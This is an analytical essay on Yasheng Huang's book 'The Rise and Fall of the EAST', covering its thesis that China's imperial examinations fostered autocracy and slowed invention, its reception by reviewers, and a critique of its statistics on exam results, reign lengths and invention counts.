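# Yasheng Huang's "The Rise and Fall of the EAST": argument, evidence and reception

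## The book's argument and how reviewers judged it

*The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) is a book by Yasheng Huang, a political economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about why autocratic rule has lasted so long in China and how it has harmed the country. The capitals in the title stand for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. Huang traces the last three to exams, specifically the keju, the imperial civil service examination that the Sui dynasty set up in 587 and the Qing court abolished in 1905. He argues that the keju made Chinese thought and ambition uniform, which protected emperors from organised rivals but also slowed invention. Huang thinks China escaped this pattern for about forty years after 1978, and that Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012, is returning the country to it.

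Yale University Press published the book on 29 August 2023. Huang comes from Beijing and went to Harvard in the 1980s, a move he discusses in Manifold's podcast interview *Yasheng Huang*. He later taught at the University of Michigan and Harvard Business School before joining MIT's Sloan School of Management, where he founded the China Lab, as China Books Review's *Yasheng Huang on Autocracy vs. Creativity* (2023) notes. The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2023) reprints the opening of the Wall Street Journal's review, which describes Huang as tired of academic journals and says he blames their specialisation for a "suboptimal supply of big ideas".

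Huang's best-known earlier book, *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008), is a history of the economic reforms in which he favoured the rural entrepreneurship of the 1980s over the state-led "Shanghai model" of the 1990s. He has since become less critical of the economics of the 1990s and more critical of the politics. In The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, he told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that the leaders of the 1990s opened the economy to the world but retreated from rural reform, and called the result "kind of a wash". While writing the new book, he noticed that in the 1980s five different people held the five top posts: party secretary, premier, president, head of the military commission and head of the Central Advisory Commission, a body of retired elders. After 1993 only the party secretary and the premier really mattered. Huang had missed this in the 2008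 book, and it helps explain why the new one is mostly about power.

### Scale and scope

Huang uses "scale" to mean uniformity and the capacity to do one thing many times over. "Scope" means variety in opinion, ideology, ethnicity and values, and competition among them. Just as a factory can make a million or a billion nails or car engines if they are all identical, a government can scale up one ideology, one curriculum or one industrial policy. Kuo extended the comparison by likening scope to a company with several product lines and different ways of doing business.

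Huang argues that a country needs both scale and scope, and that the two often conflict. Imperial China had scale at the expense of scope, so it held together but could not develop its economy. The United States today has plenty of scope but too little scale. Americans cannot agree on climate change, gun control or wearing masks in a pandemic, and Huang also blames the lack of scale for the country's failings in basic health care and schooling. He thinks India has too much scope and today's China too much scale. In a short passage that Kuo singled out, Huang suggests that democracies ease the conflict by requiring uniformity in very few things (elections, the rule of law and the separation of powers) and leaving people free in the rest.

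China's growth after 1978 looks like an exception because it happened under a one-party state. Huang explains it with a distinction from business history that the economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu had already applied to China. A "U-form" company has one finance department and one research department for the whole firm, while an "M-form" company has several competing divisions, each with its own departments. The Soviet economy was U-form, and reform-era China was M-form, with its regions as the divisions. Huang adds that the regions competed under a central party that kept control over them, so China combined economic scope with political scale.

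### The causal chain

The keju tested one subject, the Confucian classics, and in principle any man could sit it. In a 2023 interview with China Leadership Monitor, *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang says the exam's deepest effect was on habits of mind, because it taught generations of candidates, including the many who failed, to defer to authority and not to probe the doctrine they had memorised.

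From there he argues that uniformity removed the ruler's rivals. The state drew the ablest men into its service, or kept them studying in the hope of it, which left commerce, religion and independent scholarship short of talent. Huang calls the outcome a state without a society. By this he means that China's merchants, Buddhists and intellectuals had no organisations with their own money and rules, as the Catholic Church and the universities had in Europe. Rule became stable because nobody outside the state could contest it. Tyler Cowen, who read the manuscript in 2022 and wrote about it in a Marginal Revolution post titled *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, quotes Huang's point that, compared with Rome, generals and senior officials toppled very few Chinese emperors.

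Finally, Huang says that the keju stifled innovation "exactly in the same way it boosted autocracy", by discouraging curiosity and drawing talent away from science and technology. He does not argue that stability itself made China less inventive. In his account, stable rule and slow invention are both effects of the keju, so good evidence for one does little to support the other.

The argument ranges over about 2,100 years. These are the periods that matter to it.

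| Period | Dates | Place in Huang's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–206 BC | First unified empire, with direct rule through counties |
| Han | 206 BC–AD 220 | Irregular oral examinations, after a recommendation |
| Han–Sui interregnum | 220–580s | Rival kingdoms and competing ideas, so high scope |
| Sui | 581–618 | Reunification and the start of the keju |
| Tang | 618–907 | His model of a good balance between scale and scope |
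| Song | 960–1279 | Fairer and more regular examinations |
| Yuan | 1279–1368 | Mongol rulers suspend the keju, then restore it in a lesser role |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | State-funded schools prepare boys for the keju across the country |
| Qing | 1644–1912 | Last dynasty; the keju ends in 1905 |

Francis Fukuyama had already argued in *The Origins of Political Order* that China had a modern bureaucracy long before Europe did, and Huang agrees. But he objects to what he reads as a hint that the Chinese and Western paths were roughly equivalent, with China strong in scale and the West in scope. Huang replies that China "paid the price", because the Industrial Revolution happened in England.

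### The reviews

The blurbs on booksellers' pages are poor evidence of what reviewers thought of the book, though they suggest unanimous praise. Tunku Varadarajan of The Wall Street Journal calls it "riveting". James Crabtree of the Financial Times calls it "comprehensive and scholarly" and enjoys its dedication "to the autocrats of the world". The line from The Economist mostly restates the thesis. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln prints a snippet that runs together "Thought-provoking", "illuminating" and a sentence on how social science can help history. The words match a review by Xiang Gao (2024) for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, but Gao concludes that Huang "remains trapped in his version of Chinese history".

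Minxin Pei (2024) reviewed the book for The China Quarterly and Scott Moore (2024) for the Journal of Asian Studies, both in the first half of 2024. Pei, a political scientist, wrote a very favorable review. It opens by crediting Huang with an original theory of a problem that few scholars have explained persuasively, and with basing that theory on an institution, whereas earlier writers relied on political culture. Pei also praises the book's "methodological virtuosity" and "robust statistical analysis" in a passage that the publisher uses as a blurb.

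Debin Ma, an economic historian at Oxford, was much less comfortable with the statistics. Project Syndicate published his review, *China's Long March Back to Stagnation*, in January 2024, and the Taipei Times reprinted it. Ma thinks the book is courageous and agrees with its central economic claim, that markets, not the state, produced China's forty years of growth. But he says that Huang's database of inventions mixes disparate items under varying definitions, and that the conclusions Huang draws from it may leave some historians "gasping for air". He also calls Huang's contrasts between China and the West simplistic, though helpful in the search for patterns, and disputes several of Huang's claims about the examinations under the Qing.

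Ma's doubts about the 1980s challenge Huang's framework more directly. Huang treats that decade as the high point of political variety in Communist China. Ma was a student then and shares the nostalgia, but he remembers a very poor country with a massive state sector and hardly any recognised private property. The fastest growth, and most of the privatisation, came after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when political scope had shrunk. Huang answers that globalisation supplied new scope after 1989. He also argues, in ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, that each increment of growth in the 1980s did far more for rural incomes than growth did under later leaders. This second answer is fair about who gained, but it doesn't address Ma's point about total growth, so Huang's defence on that point depends on the first.

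Ma also criticises the link between the imperial and modern halves of the book. Huang likens the keju to growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which the Communist Party long used to judge its local officials. Ma finds this "conceptually confusing" because the keju decided who could enter office and did not measure how officials performed once there, and because GDP would have meant nothing to emperors who cared above all about order. Huang had already limited the comparison when he told Kuo that any large organisation needs a consistent yardstick so that people accept promotions as fair. The analogy holds in that narrow sense, but it gives little support to his stronger claim, to China Leadership Monitor, that the party "adapted, extended, and improved upon" the keju system.

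Gao argues that Huang tries to explain too much with a handful of variables, which tends to push other factors aside. She says that in his account, European colonialism, the fall of the Qing, the war with Japan, the Communist victory and the Cultural Revolution barely disturb an authoritarian norm to which China keeps returning. Ma makes a related point about determinism. He says that nobody can explain why the constitutional reforms of 1898 to 1911 and the early Republic's parliament failed without considering Meiji Japan and Bolshevik Russia.

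I would not call Huang a strict determinist on this evidence, and neither quite do they.

Huang said that if the political reforms of the 1980s had continued past 1989, he "would have probably written a different book". He also points to Taiwan, which shared the keju inheritance and became a democracy, and attributes the difference to Taiwan's independent church and social groups and its exposure to Western ideas. Both examples weaken the charge of determinism, but they also weaken the theory somewhat, because they mean that a few decades of different politics can outweigh thirteen centuries of examinations.

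Gao praises the chapters on the modern party. She thinks the M-form analysis explains well why regions competed for growth while neglecting the environment. She also values the account of the 1980s leadership, including Deng Xiaoping's decision to abolish the Central Advisory Commission, because that account is not driven by theory.

The remaining reviewers mostly accept the framework. Ann Scott Tyson, in The Christian Science Monitor's *The secret to Chinese civilization's longevity?*, recommends the book to scholars and general readers for its fresh data and wit. Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* applies the framework to the gaokao, China's college entrance examination, and raises no serious objection. Yousuf and Garodia, in *How China Uses Social Homogeneity to Build Autocracy*, a review for the Rising Asia Journal, name breadth at the expense of depth as a possible limitation, one they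 say Huang identifies himself. Cowen calls the book probably one of the best on China and expects critics to contest many of its claims.

### Whether scale and scope can be measured

Huang expected readers to object that he had taken on four enormous subjects at once. His defence is that one "pretty tight framework", scale and scope, connects them. This defence has some merit, since the framework lets a reader see how a claim about schooling bears on a claim about coups or inventions, which a set of separate essays would not show. But scale and scope could connect almost any subjects if the terms are defined loosely enough.

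Huang uses "scale" in two senses. He defines it to China Leadership Monitor as homogeneity, but then discusses China's "size advantage" in government support, skilled people and markets. With Kuo, he counted research spending as scale and said that only the United States spends more than China, yet he also described the United States as short of scale, meaning that Americans lack agreement rather than money or size. When Kuo suggested that the open North China Plain favoured a large state, which then needed something like the keju, Huang agreed but answered that India and the United States are also large and have never been uniform. Here he properly separates size from uniformity, and his argument needs scale to mean uniformity.

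Some parts of the framework can be measured before the outcome is known. A researcher can count the rival states on Chinese territory in a given century or the people who share power at the top of the party, and can check whether churches and universities control their own funds. Huang's team measures state support by the share of inventors on the government payroll. A claim such as "fewer independent centres of power, fewer inventions" can therefore be tested and found false.

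Huang concedes that the right balance between scale and scope for a country is "a bit of a guesswork". He offers no common unit for the two and no threshold at which either becomes excessive, so "balanced" risks becoming a label for periods that went well. He counts the Tang as balanced, for example, even though it kept the keju and the empress Wu Zetian opened it to more people. Lawfare's reviewer attributes the Qin's rapid fall to too much scale and too little scope, because its uniform laws ignored the variety of a newly conquered empire. But by Huang's account later dynasties also had too little scope, and they lasted for centuries. The obvious difference is that the keju gave ambitious men a reason to support the system. This explanation may well be right, but it rests on the examination, and the balance of scale and scope adds little to it.

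The same worry applies to Huang's explanation of reform-era China's success. He says that the country borrowed scope from abroad, as when a scientist moved from Tsinghua University to MIT and gained its academic freedom, or when a start-up used Hong Kong's legal and financial system. These mechanisms are plausible, but if a country can borrow scope, a defender of the theory can probably find some behind nearly any success. Avoiding this problem requires specifying in advance which sources of scope matter and what should happen when they disappear. Huang has done part of this for present-day China. He dates the end of the reform era to 2018, says that little but government support remains, and conjectures that the country cannot keep up its earlier rate of success on that alone.

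## How the examinations supported autocratic rule

The keju could shape the country's habits only if large numbers of men spent years on it, and by the Ming dynasty they did. Boys started memorising characters between the ages of three and five. They went on to the Confucian classics, which run to some 400,000 characters and phrases by the count Huang gives in *The Exam that Broke Society*, an essay adapted from the book. About a million men regularly took the qualifying tests, and some 400 eventually reached the final round.

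The Ming held the examinations every three years, in three rounds. *Networks rewired* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Huang co-wrote, describes the procedure. About 4 per cent of candidates passed the provincial examination in August. Those who passed could sit the metropolitan examination in Beijing the following February, and try again three years later if they failed. Clerks replaced each man's name with a number, and 200 to 300 copyists recopied every essay so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Those who passed the metropolitan examination went on to the palace examination in March, where the examiners knew who they were. Everyone who sat it became a jinshi, a holder of the highest degree, and could expect an official post, but men who ranked high advanced faster.

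The average jinshi was about 32 when he earned the degree. Gui Youguang, a sixteenth-century candidate, failed the provincial examination six times before passing it at 34. He became a jinshi only at 59, near the bottom of his class, and died at 65.

### Three rulers and a narrowing curriculum

Huang credits three rulers with building this system. Wendi, the Sui founder, turned the Han dynasty's irregular oral tests into regular examinations and, Huang says, admitted many men whom no official had recommended. Wu Zetian, who dominated the Tang court in the later seventh century, drew more candidates from lower social groups and questioned candidates herself, a practice that grew into the palace examination. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming in 1368, paid for free schools that prepared boys for the keju. Huang told The China Project there were about 2,300 of these schools, nearly one for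 each administrative unit in the empire.

Meanwhile, the curriculum narrowed. Early examiners asked about a wide range of subjects, but after the Song, candidates increasingly had to fill in words missing from Confucian passages. The Mongol Yuan dynasty then accepted only Neo-Confucian commentaries. Huang considers Neo-Confucianism, the version of the doctrine worked out by the Song scholar Zhu Xi, more insistent on obedience to the ruler. The Ming added the "eight-legged essay", which had eight sections in a fixed order and six to twelve paired sentences.

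Huang guesses that emperors chose Confucianism because screening a huge pool of candidates required a long, difficult body of text with definite answers. He counts 11,184 paragraphs in Confucian works from before the Han, against 1,783 for Legalism, a rival school that favoured strict law, and 1,161 for Daoism. But the counts cover only surviving texts, and generations of Confucian officials had good reason to preserve their own.

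The exams developed more gradually than Huang suggests. Officials had examined nominated men since the Han, and the practice never entirely stopped between the Han and the Sui. A Sui edict of 607 still required senior officials to nominate the candidates. A Tang edict of 622 repeated this requirement but, at the very end, also allowed men without a nomination to put themselves forward. Huang presents the opening of the exam as a plan to "disrupt, weaken, and decimate" the aristocracy. Yet no surviving Tang source mentions aristocratic protest, although Chinese chroniclers recorded fierce fights over other reforms.

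At first, the keju gave aristocrats little reason to protest. Under the first two Tang emperors, fewer than 22 per cent of chief ministers had entered office through the examinations, and nearly all of those came from prestigious families. The share of chief ministers who had entered this way rose to about 62 per cent in the first half of the eighth century and 85 per cent in the ninth.

By the late eighth century, emperors clearly understood that the exam could help them weaken powerful families. In 789 an emperor demoted an examiner for passing too many sons of high officials, and ninth-century emperors removed such candidates from the pass lists. In 985 the Song emperor Taizong revoked the degrees of three senior officials' relatives, saying that people would suspect favouritism even if the men had talent. These cases support Huang's claim that the exam weakened powerful families, but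 they date its deliberate use for that purpose to about two centuries after the Sui.

In *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change* (2026), Clair Yang, a political economist at the University of Washington who often writes with Huang, likens the exam to an inheritance tax on political power. A duke's eldest son normally became the next duke, while a Chinese minister's son might spend decades preparing for a test he could fail.

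### The state without organised society

Huang argues that imperial China was a state without a society because the keju absorbed the time, talent and ambition that independent organisations would have needed. In Europe, merchants had guilds and the Church once had an army. Huang's closest Chinese example of a learned society is the Donglin Academy, which faded after its Song founders died. Scholars revived it in 1604 as a political force, and court eunuchs had crushed it by 1625.

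He also thinks the order of events mattered. The British and American civil services developed after legislatures, parties and churches were established, and had to compete with them for able people. China's bureaucracy came first and had few competitors.

In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang illustrates the difference with two monarchs. Henry VIII, who ruled England from 1509 to 1547, needed the pope's permission to end his marriage and marry Anne Boleyn. The Wanli emperor, who ruled from 1573 to 1620, met resistance from his own officials, and only when he tried to make his third son his heir. Later he neglected government altogether, and nobody tried to remove him.

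Henry VIII broke with Rome and got his marriage, while the Wanli emperor gave way to his officials and named his eldest son as heir in 1601. An emperor with no outside rivals could still lose to his own officials. But Wanli's officials had no money, troops or legal standing of their own, so they could obstruct him but not replace him. Huang argues that remonstrance, the custom by which officials criticised the emperor, depended on the emperor's tolerance and so worked worst under the rulers who most needed criticism.

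Huang's claim that China lacked organised society is still too sweeping. Zheng and colleagues describe associations that officials from the same region began founding in Beijing by about 1410, often with their own buildings. The associations eventually numbered about 400, and their members planned disaster relief for their home regions and formed political alliances. These officials owed their careers to the throne, so their associations were not comparable to an independent church, but the keju created new elite networks as well as weakening old ones.

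The timing is also a problem, because Huang concedes that Chinese society was still "embryonic" when the keju arrived. If China had no independent universities or guilds in 587, the keju cannot have destroyed them and at most kept them from forming, which is much harder to prove.

### Family background and exam results

The main statistical evidence that the keju kept rivals from power comes from Ming records. In *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, Huang and Yang (2022) studied 12,752 exam candidates. They estimated a candidate's family wealth from the number of his wives, and his political connections from his father's official position. Neither measure had a detectable effect on results in the first two rounds, but in the palace examination, men with more wives did worse. Huang and Yang suggest that emperors deliberately held back wealthy families, who had a source of power independent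 of the crown.

Huang admits that counting wives is a crude measure, and told Kuo that the records contain no information on landholding. The more serious limitation is that the sample almost certainly contains only men who passed. Zheng and colleagues use the same number, 12,752 jinshi from 46 examinations between 1400 and 1580, and explain that the archives cover only successful candidates. The analysis therefore compares ranks among men who passed, and cannot show whether a rich boy was more likely than a poor one to pass.

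Suppose wealth made a boy ten times as likely to become a jinshi, because his family could afford tutors and do without his earnings for years. Rich men would then fill the pass list, but they could still be spread evenly from top to bottom. Selection could even hide an advantage that wealth gave in the rankings, since a poor man who passed despite worse preparation was probably unusually able and would rank well for that reason.

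The effects in the palace examination are also small. Zheng and colleagues estimate them in a similar analysis, measuring wealth as the number of a man's wives and concubines multiplied by land per head in his province. Their coefficient for having a father in office is indistinguishable from zero in the metropolitan examination (0.013). In the palace examination it is 0.132, so of two otherwise similar men, the official's son would rank higher about 53 times in 100. The wealth coefficient there is −0.008, so a man one standard deviation richer than another would rank higher about 49 times in 100.

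Wealth lowered a candidate's result in the palace examination very slightly, and political connections raised it by somewhat more. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's view that emperors used the examination to sideline people with power of their own. *Favoritism in Meritocracy*, another study of the Ming, also finds that men from the same province or prefecture as a grand secretary, one of the court's top officials, tended to get better palace results.

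Even the anonymous metropolitan round was not fully blind, because examiners needed some information about where candidates came from to apply regional quotas. Zhu Yuanzhang ordered the quotas in 1397 after discovering that every successful candidate came from the south, and the court enforced them from 1427. Zheng and colleagues find that examiners ranked men from their own provinces a little higher.

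Rich families could also buy official posts. Huang and Yang cite the historian Ping-ti Ho's figures for the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the keju supplied about 50 to 70 per cent of officials. Another 20 to 40 per cent bought their posts, and only 1 per cent inherited them. These figures strongly support the claim that the keju displaced a hereditary aristocracy, but not the claim that it kept rich families out of office.

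Huang told ChinaTalk that exam scores were independent of family background "going back to the 6th century", but Ming records cannot show this for earlier dynasties. In the early Tang, a powerful official stepped in to have two brothers nominated, and the chronicler credited him with getting both through. Wen, Wang and Hout (2024) provide some separate evidence for the Tang. They studied epitaphs and found that a father's or grandfather's rank did not consistently predict exam success. But families who could afford epitaphs were already privileged, so this finding concerns fairness within the elite and leaves out farmers' sons.

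### How long emperors ruled

Huang's book also compares the length of emperors' reigns before and after the keju. According to *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web page that compares several datasets, the average reign in the book is 16 years for emperors up to and including the Sui dynasty and 25 years for later emperors. The p-value is 0.043, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100.

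The test treats each dynasty as one observation, with six in the first group and seven in the second. The 361-year Han–Sui interregnum therefore counts as much as the usurper Wang Mang's 16 years. With thirteen observations, one doubtful entry can change the result.

Yuhua Wang, a political scientist at Harvard, has data on individual rulers from research for his 2022 book. He introduces the book in VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*. The web page gives averages for his 249 rulers alongside Huang's.

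| Period | Average reign, Huang (years) | Average reign, Wang (years) | Rulers deposed, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 7 | 6.0 | 33% |
| Western Han | 24 (whole Han) | 17.1 | 7% |
| Eastern Han | 24 (whole Han) | 15.9 | 17% |
| Han–Sui interregnum | not listed | 10.3 | 40% |
| Sui | 17 | 16.0 | 25% |
| Tang | 19 | 13.8 | 30% |
| Five Dynasties (907–960) | not listed | 9.8 | 30% |
| Northern Song | 28 (whole Song) | 23.2 | 0% |
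| Southern Song | 28 (whole Song) | 17.2 | 21% |
| Yuan | 28 | 8.9 | 22% |
| Ming | 22 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Qing | 36 | 28.7 | 11% |

The Yuan figure stands out because the dynasty lasted 97 years, so an average reign of 28 years implies three or four emperors, but Wang's data include nine. If the two missing averages are filled in from Huang's group means, replacing 28 years with 9 lowers the later average to about 22 years and raises the p-value to roughly 0.2. With Wang's averages throughout, the two groups average about 14 and 17 years, and the p-value is near 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

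Wang's figures on depositions give Huang more support, though they also point to a later date. Emperors lost their thrones less often under the Han, before the keju existed, than under the Tang, which used it. The rates fall mainly from the Song onward, when the exam was well established. But the Song founder also brought the army under civilian control, which could by itself explain why there were fewer coups. The size of the fall is uncertain too. The web page describes a smoothed deposition rate of 55 per cent around the year 1000, which is hard to reconcile with its figures of 30 per cent for the Five Dynasties and zero for the Northern Song.

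Zhiwu Chen and Zhan Lin (2026) studied 341 emperors in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* reports that they found no long-run increase in the length of reigns. They did find that killings of rulers became rarer after about 700, but the same happened in Europe, and both rates were close to zero by 1800. Huang could answer with his and Yang's argument that European rulers became safer by sharing power with parliaments, while Chinese rulers relied on the keju. That may be right, but if rulers grew safer in both places, the trend in China alone is weak evidence that the keju protected them.

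### Purges and geography

Huang also told ChinaTalk that emperors before the keju often executed ministers who disagreed with them, whereas ministers who disagreed with later emperors usually resigned. He thinks this changed because men trained for the exam might dispute a policy but accepted the emperor's right to rule. He gave no figures in the interview.

*Noble No More* (2023), by Chen, Fan and a third co-author, gives a less peaceful account than Huang's. It uses official biographies from 265 to 1644 and finds that after 605, officials whose last post was in local government were more likely to be purged than those in central ministries. The paper treats the local officials as commoners and the central ones as aristocrats, which is a doubtful way to sort them. Its use of 605 as the starting date is also doubtful, because only men with a nomination could sit the exam that year. The finding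 doesn't refute Huang, because one group can face a higher relative risk of being purged even while executions become rarer overall.

Kuo suggests that geography produced the large state first and that the state then needed the keju. This is harder to dismiss, because the order of events fits. The Qin and Han governed a united empire centuries before the keju. The Sui, following the northern kingdom it replaced, then took the appointment of local staff away from prefects, so the court had many more posts to fill and needed a way to choose among candidates it did not know.

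Huang replies that India and the United States are large without being uniform, which is a good defence of his claim that the keju made China uniform. But he also credits the exam with keeping China united, and the late Tang fits that claim poorly. The exam may have tied ambitious men to the court, but after 755 military governors took many provinces out of the court's control, even as the share of chief ministers who had entered office through the keju kept rising.

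## Whether uniformity slowed Chinese invention

Huang also blames the keju for a slowdown in Chinese invention. In doing so, he takes up a version of what historians call the Needham question. Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became the leading Western historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science had its "meteoric rise" only in the West, at the time of Galileo (quoted in Inference). In *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024), a Harvard University talk announcement, Huang asks a slightly different question, which is why China led the world in technology but failed to industrialise. The two questions may have different answers, because a country can produce many useful devices without developing mathematical physics.

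Needham and most later writers date China's decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century. *The Invention of Everything*, the Royal Society for Asian Affairs' account of Needham's work, says China reached a plateau in the seventeenth century. Huang objects that Needham based his curve on judgement and dated the decline by the rise of Western science, which reveals little about when China itself slowed. He thinks Chinese inventiveness started to fall about a thousand years earlier, after the Sui reunified the country.

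Other scholars had already blamed the examinations. The sociologist Toby Huff made a similar argument in 1993, which Miao Wei describes in *关于“李约瑟问题”，我看了三本书* (苗, 2026), a magazine column on three books about the Needham question. Huff argued that European law let universities and professional bodies govern themselves, while the keju tied Chinese scholars' careers and thinking to the state. Huang's main addition is a count of inventions.

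### How Huang counted inventions

The Christian Science Monitor dates Huang's database projects to 2014. The national science foundations of the United States and China rejected his applications, so he raised private money. With several Chinese academics and some 40 research assistants, he spent six years digitising records of inventions from the work of Chinese historians of science and from Needham's *Science and Civilisation in China*. The database has more than 10,000 entries, from the fifth century BC to the end of the nineteenth century. The team divided the number of inventions in each period by historians' estimates of the population.

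Huang presented the results at Stanford in September 2023. *Lessons of History*, a summary of the lecture by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, lists three eras: a peak from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD, a first decline from the sixth to the thirteenth century, and a second from the thirteenth to the twentieth. Huang told ChinaTalk that the highest point came in the Han–Sui interregnum. But neither the summary nor his interviews give counts by period, and his team does not appear to have made the data public. Outsiders therefore can't judge how high the peak is, or how many doubtful entries it would take to remove it.

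Dividing the number of inventions by population greatly affects the result. Suppose people in China make 100 inventions in a century when the population is 50 million, or two per million. If they make 100 again in a later century, when the population is 100 million, the measure halves to one per million. China's actual population grew from roughly 60 million under the Han to more than 400 million by the mid-nineteenth century, so the late Qing would have needed about seven times as many inventions to match the Han on this measure.

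Inventions per head is a reasonable measure of whether people became less inventive, since a larger population contains more potential inventors, but it is a worse measure of a country's technology. Once somebody has designed a wheelbarrow, 100 million people can use the design as easily as 50 million, so technology can keep improving while inventions per head fall. Histories of technology also tend to record only the first person to invent something. As a population grows, more of its clever people will reinvent things that already exist, and the rate per head will fall even if nobody becomes less curious. A count for Europe on the same basis would show how much of the Chinese fall was unusual.

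The population figures are also weakest for the period that matters most to Huang. Tax registers listed about 56 million people in 157 and about 16 million in 280. Many had died in the wars between those dates, but governments had also lost track of many taxpayers. Historians try to correct for the undercount, but if they correct too little, the interregnum will look more inventive than it was.

Huang supports the count with a measure of "textual richness", which another group of researchers based on how often writers referred to texts from each era. The interregnum scores highest. Older texts have had longer to attract references, which could explain why the interregnum scores higher than the Ming but not why it scores higher than the Han. The measure is useful evidence of a lively literary culture, though we can learn little about technology from it.

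Huang also finds more inventions when Buddhism was more widespread, and takes this as a sign that competing ideas helped. But Buddhism spread through China during the interregnum, so the finding may largely repeat the main result. Buddhism also brought foreign books and travellers, which could have encouraged invention even without competition between doctrines.

Huang's last supporting measure is the share of inventors on the state payroll. He told The China Project that this share was "very substantial" and that invention declined when scope disappeared, which he uses to argue that government support was not enough by itself. But the share also weakens his claim that the keju drew talent away from technology, because many people were evidently able to both work for the state and invent. Shen Kuo, the best-known scientist of the Song, had passed the keju and served as an official.

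### The Song dynasty

The Song dynasty is the most obvious problem for Huang's dating. It began more than three centuries after the keju, yet Huang credits it with gunpowder, printing and the compass, three of China's "four great inventions". When the podcaster Ilari Mäkelä raised this in the ChinaTalk interview, Huang agreed that it was a challenge. He answered that his team had since developed a measure of each invention's importance, and that the interregnum still came first when major inventions counted for more. He gave the interregnum's advances in pure mathematics as an example of its less well-known achievements.

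This answer may be right, but that depends on how the team chose the weights. Fame would be a poor basis for them. *The Four Great Inventions*, a dissertation on technology and nationalism in modern China, traces the famous list through Mao's 1939 version, the popular press of the early 1950s and reform-era diplomacy. Weighting by economic effect would probably favour printing and gunpowder over pure mathematics, and so help the Song. Some of the credit belongs to the Tang, when people already printed from carved wooden blocks and alchemists probably knew of gunpowder, but the Tang also had the keju.

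Dong Guangbi's essay on China's scientific tradition, *中国科学传统及其世界意义* (董, 2015), gives Huang some independent support. Dong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, places one of three high points of Chinese science in the Northern and Southern Dynasties, which fall within the interregnum. But he places the other two in the Northern Song and the late Ming, when the keju was well established. He blames the later failure on a series of shocks: the invasion that cost the Song northern China in 1127, the change of dynasty in 1644 and the opium crisis of 1839. Dong is judging science and Huang is counting inventions per head, so they could both be partly right, but a high point in the late Ming is hard to reconcile with thirteen centuries of decline.

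Huang accepts that commerce probably helped the Song invent. He argues that it could not have started an industrial revolution by itself, because Chinese merchants always worked under political restrictions. He also notes that the Song produced Neo-Confucianism while Buddhism declined. Xu's study from the London School of Economics counts the Tang and Song as the most prosperous periods in Chinese history. If that is right, inventions per head were falling while the economy did unusually well.

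China may have been held back by underuse of its inventions rather than by their number. *Rapid Invention, Slow Industrialization, and the Absent Entrepreneur in Medieval China* starts from the apparent fact that almost none of China's early inventions were used to their full potential. A database that counts each invention once, whether one workshop or a million farms used it, cannot detect such underuse.

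### War and division

Kuo suggested to Huang that war might explain the pattern. China's divided periods were extremely violent, and rulers at war want better weapons. Huang accepts the correlation but replies that war only creates demand for technology, and that someone still has to supply the ideas. His example is the Manhattan Project, which had government money but also relied on scientists who had fled Hitler and who argued freely with one another.

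Huang plans to test whether war explains the interregnum's inventiveness by separating military inventions from civilian ones. If the period was just as inventive outside warfare, war cannot be the whole explanation. The test is good but imperfect, because some advances, such as better iron, improve both ploughs and swords. Huang's point about pure mathematics already gives him some support, since it was hardly a military invention.

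The Five Dynasties period, from 907 to 960, is a problem for any theory that relies on division alone. China broke up again and the rival states fought one another, but Huang finds no burst of invention. He suggests that the period may have been too short, and that Confucian orthodoxy had by then ended much of the competition between ideas. He calls the second point a "weaker defense", but I think it is the more interesting one, because the northern dynasties kept holding examinations. If division failed to revive invention while the keju continued, the keju is more likely to be the cause of the slowdown. But the period lasted only 53 years, about a seventh of the length of the interregnum, so this is slight evidence.

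Huang calls the Song a unified empire, but it faced strong rival states to the north, and after 1127 one of them, the Jin, ruled northern China. A defender of Huang could therefore attribute Song inventiveness to political competition. Huang would need to classify the Song before looking at its inventions, or his theory could explain either a high or a low rate of invention.

### Needham's selection and the unpublished book

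Kuo also pointed out that an invention enters the database because Needham listed it. Huang replied that he had "no independent capability to second-guess Needham" and that scholars have to build on earlier work. He is irritated by critics who dismiss the data without offering their own. His complaint is fair up to a point, but the lack of a better source does not remove any bias in Needham's list.

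Needham wanted to show how often China had been ahead of Europe, so he was probably more interested in a Chinese device from the year 400 that Europe lacked than in one from 1700 that Europe already had. This bias could exaggerate the later decline, but it explains much less of a fall beginning in the sixth century, when China was still well ahead. Coverage may also be uneven across fields, since the Needham Research Institute lists some parts of the series as still in preparation.

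Surviving records probably cover later periods better, because far more books survive from after printing began, and this makes an early peak in inventions more impressive. But tradition can also date inventions too early. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Great Chinese inventions* (2024), for example, repeats the common attribution of tofu to Liu An, a Han prince. Attributions of this kind would add to the early count.

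A simple check would be to count Needham's entries and the Chinese historians' entries separately. Lu Jiaxi edited a large Chinese series on the subject, which Dai (2019) compares with Needham's in *Epitome of Research on the History of Science and Technology in China*. If both sets of entries showed the same peak, Needham's personal interests would be a less likely explanation for it.

Few specialists have commented on the database itself. Debin Ma criticises it most directly, for its mixed items and shifting definitions. In a favourable notice, the political scientist John Mueller repeats the claim that the system stifled invention early. Many historians of science reject the Needham question. An article in Education About Asia calls the focus on China's "failure" to develop modern science "historiographically misguided", and a review of *中國史新論* (New Perspectives on Chinese History) and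 two other collections suggests abandoning the Needham paradigm. This objection applies less to Huang's comparison of China with its own past than to his use of the result to explain why England industrialised first.

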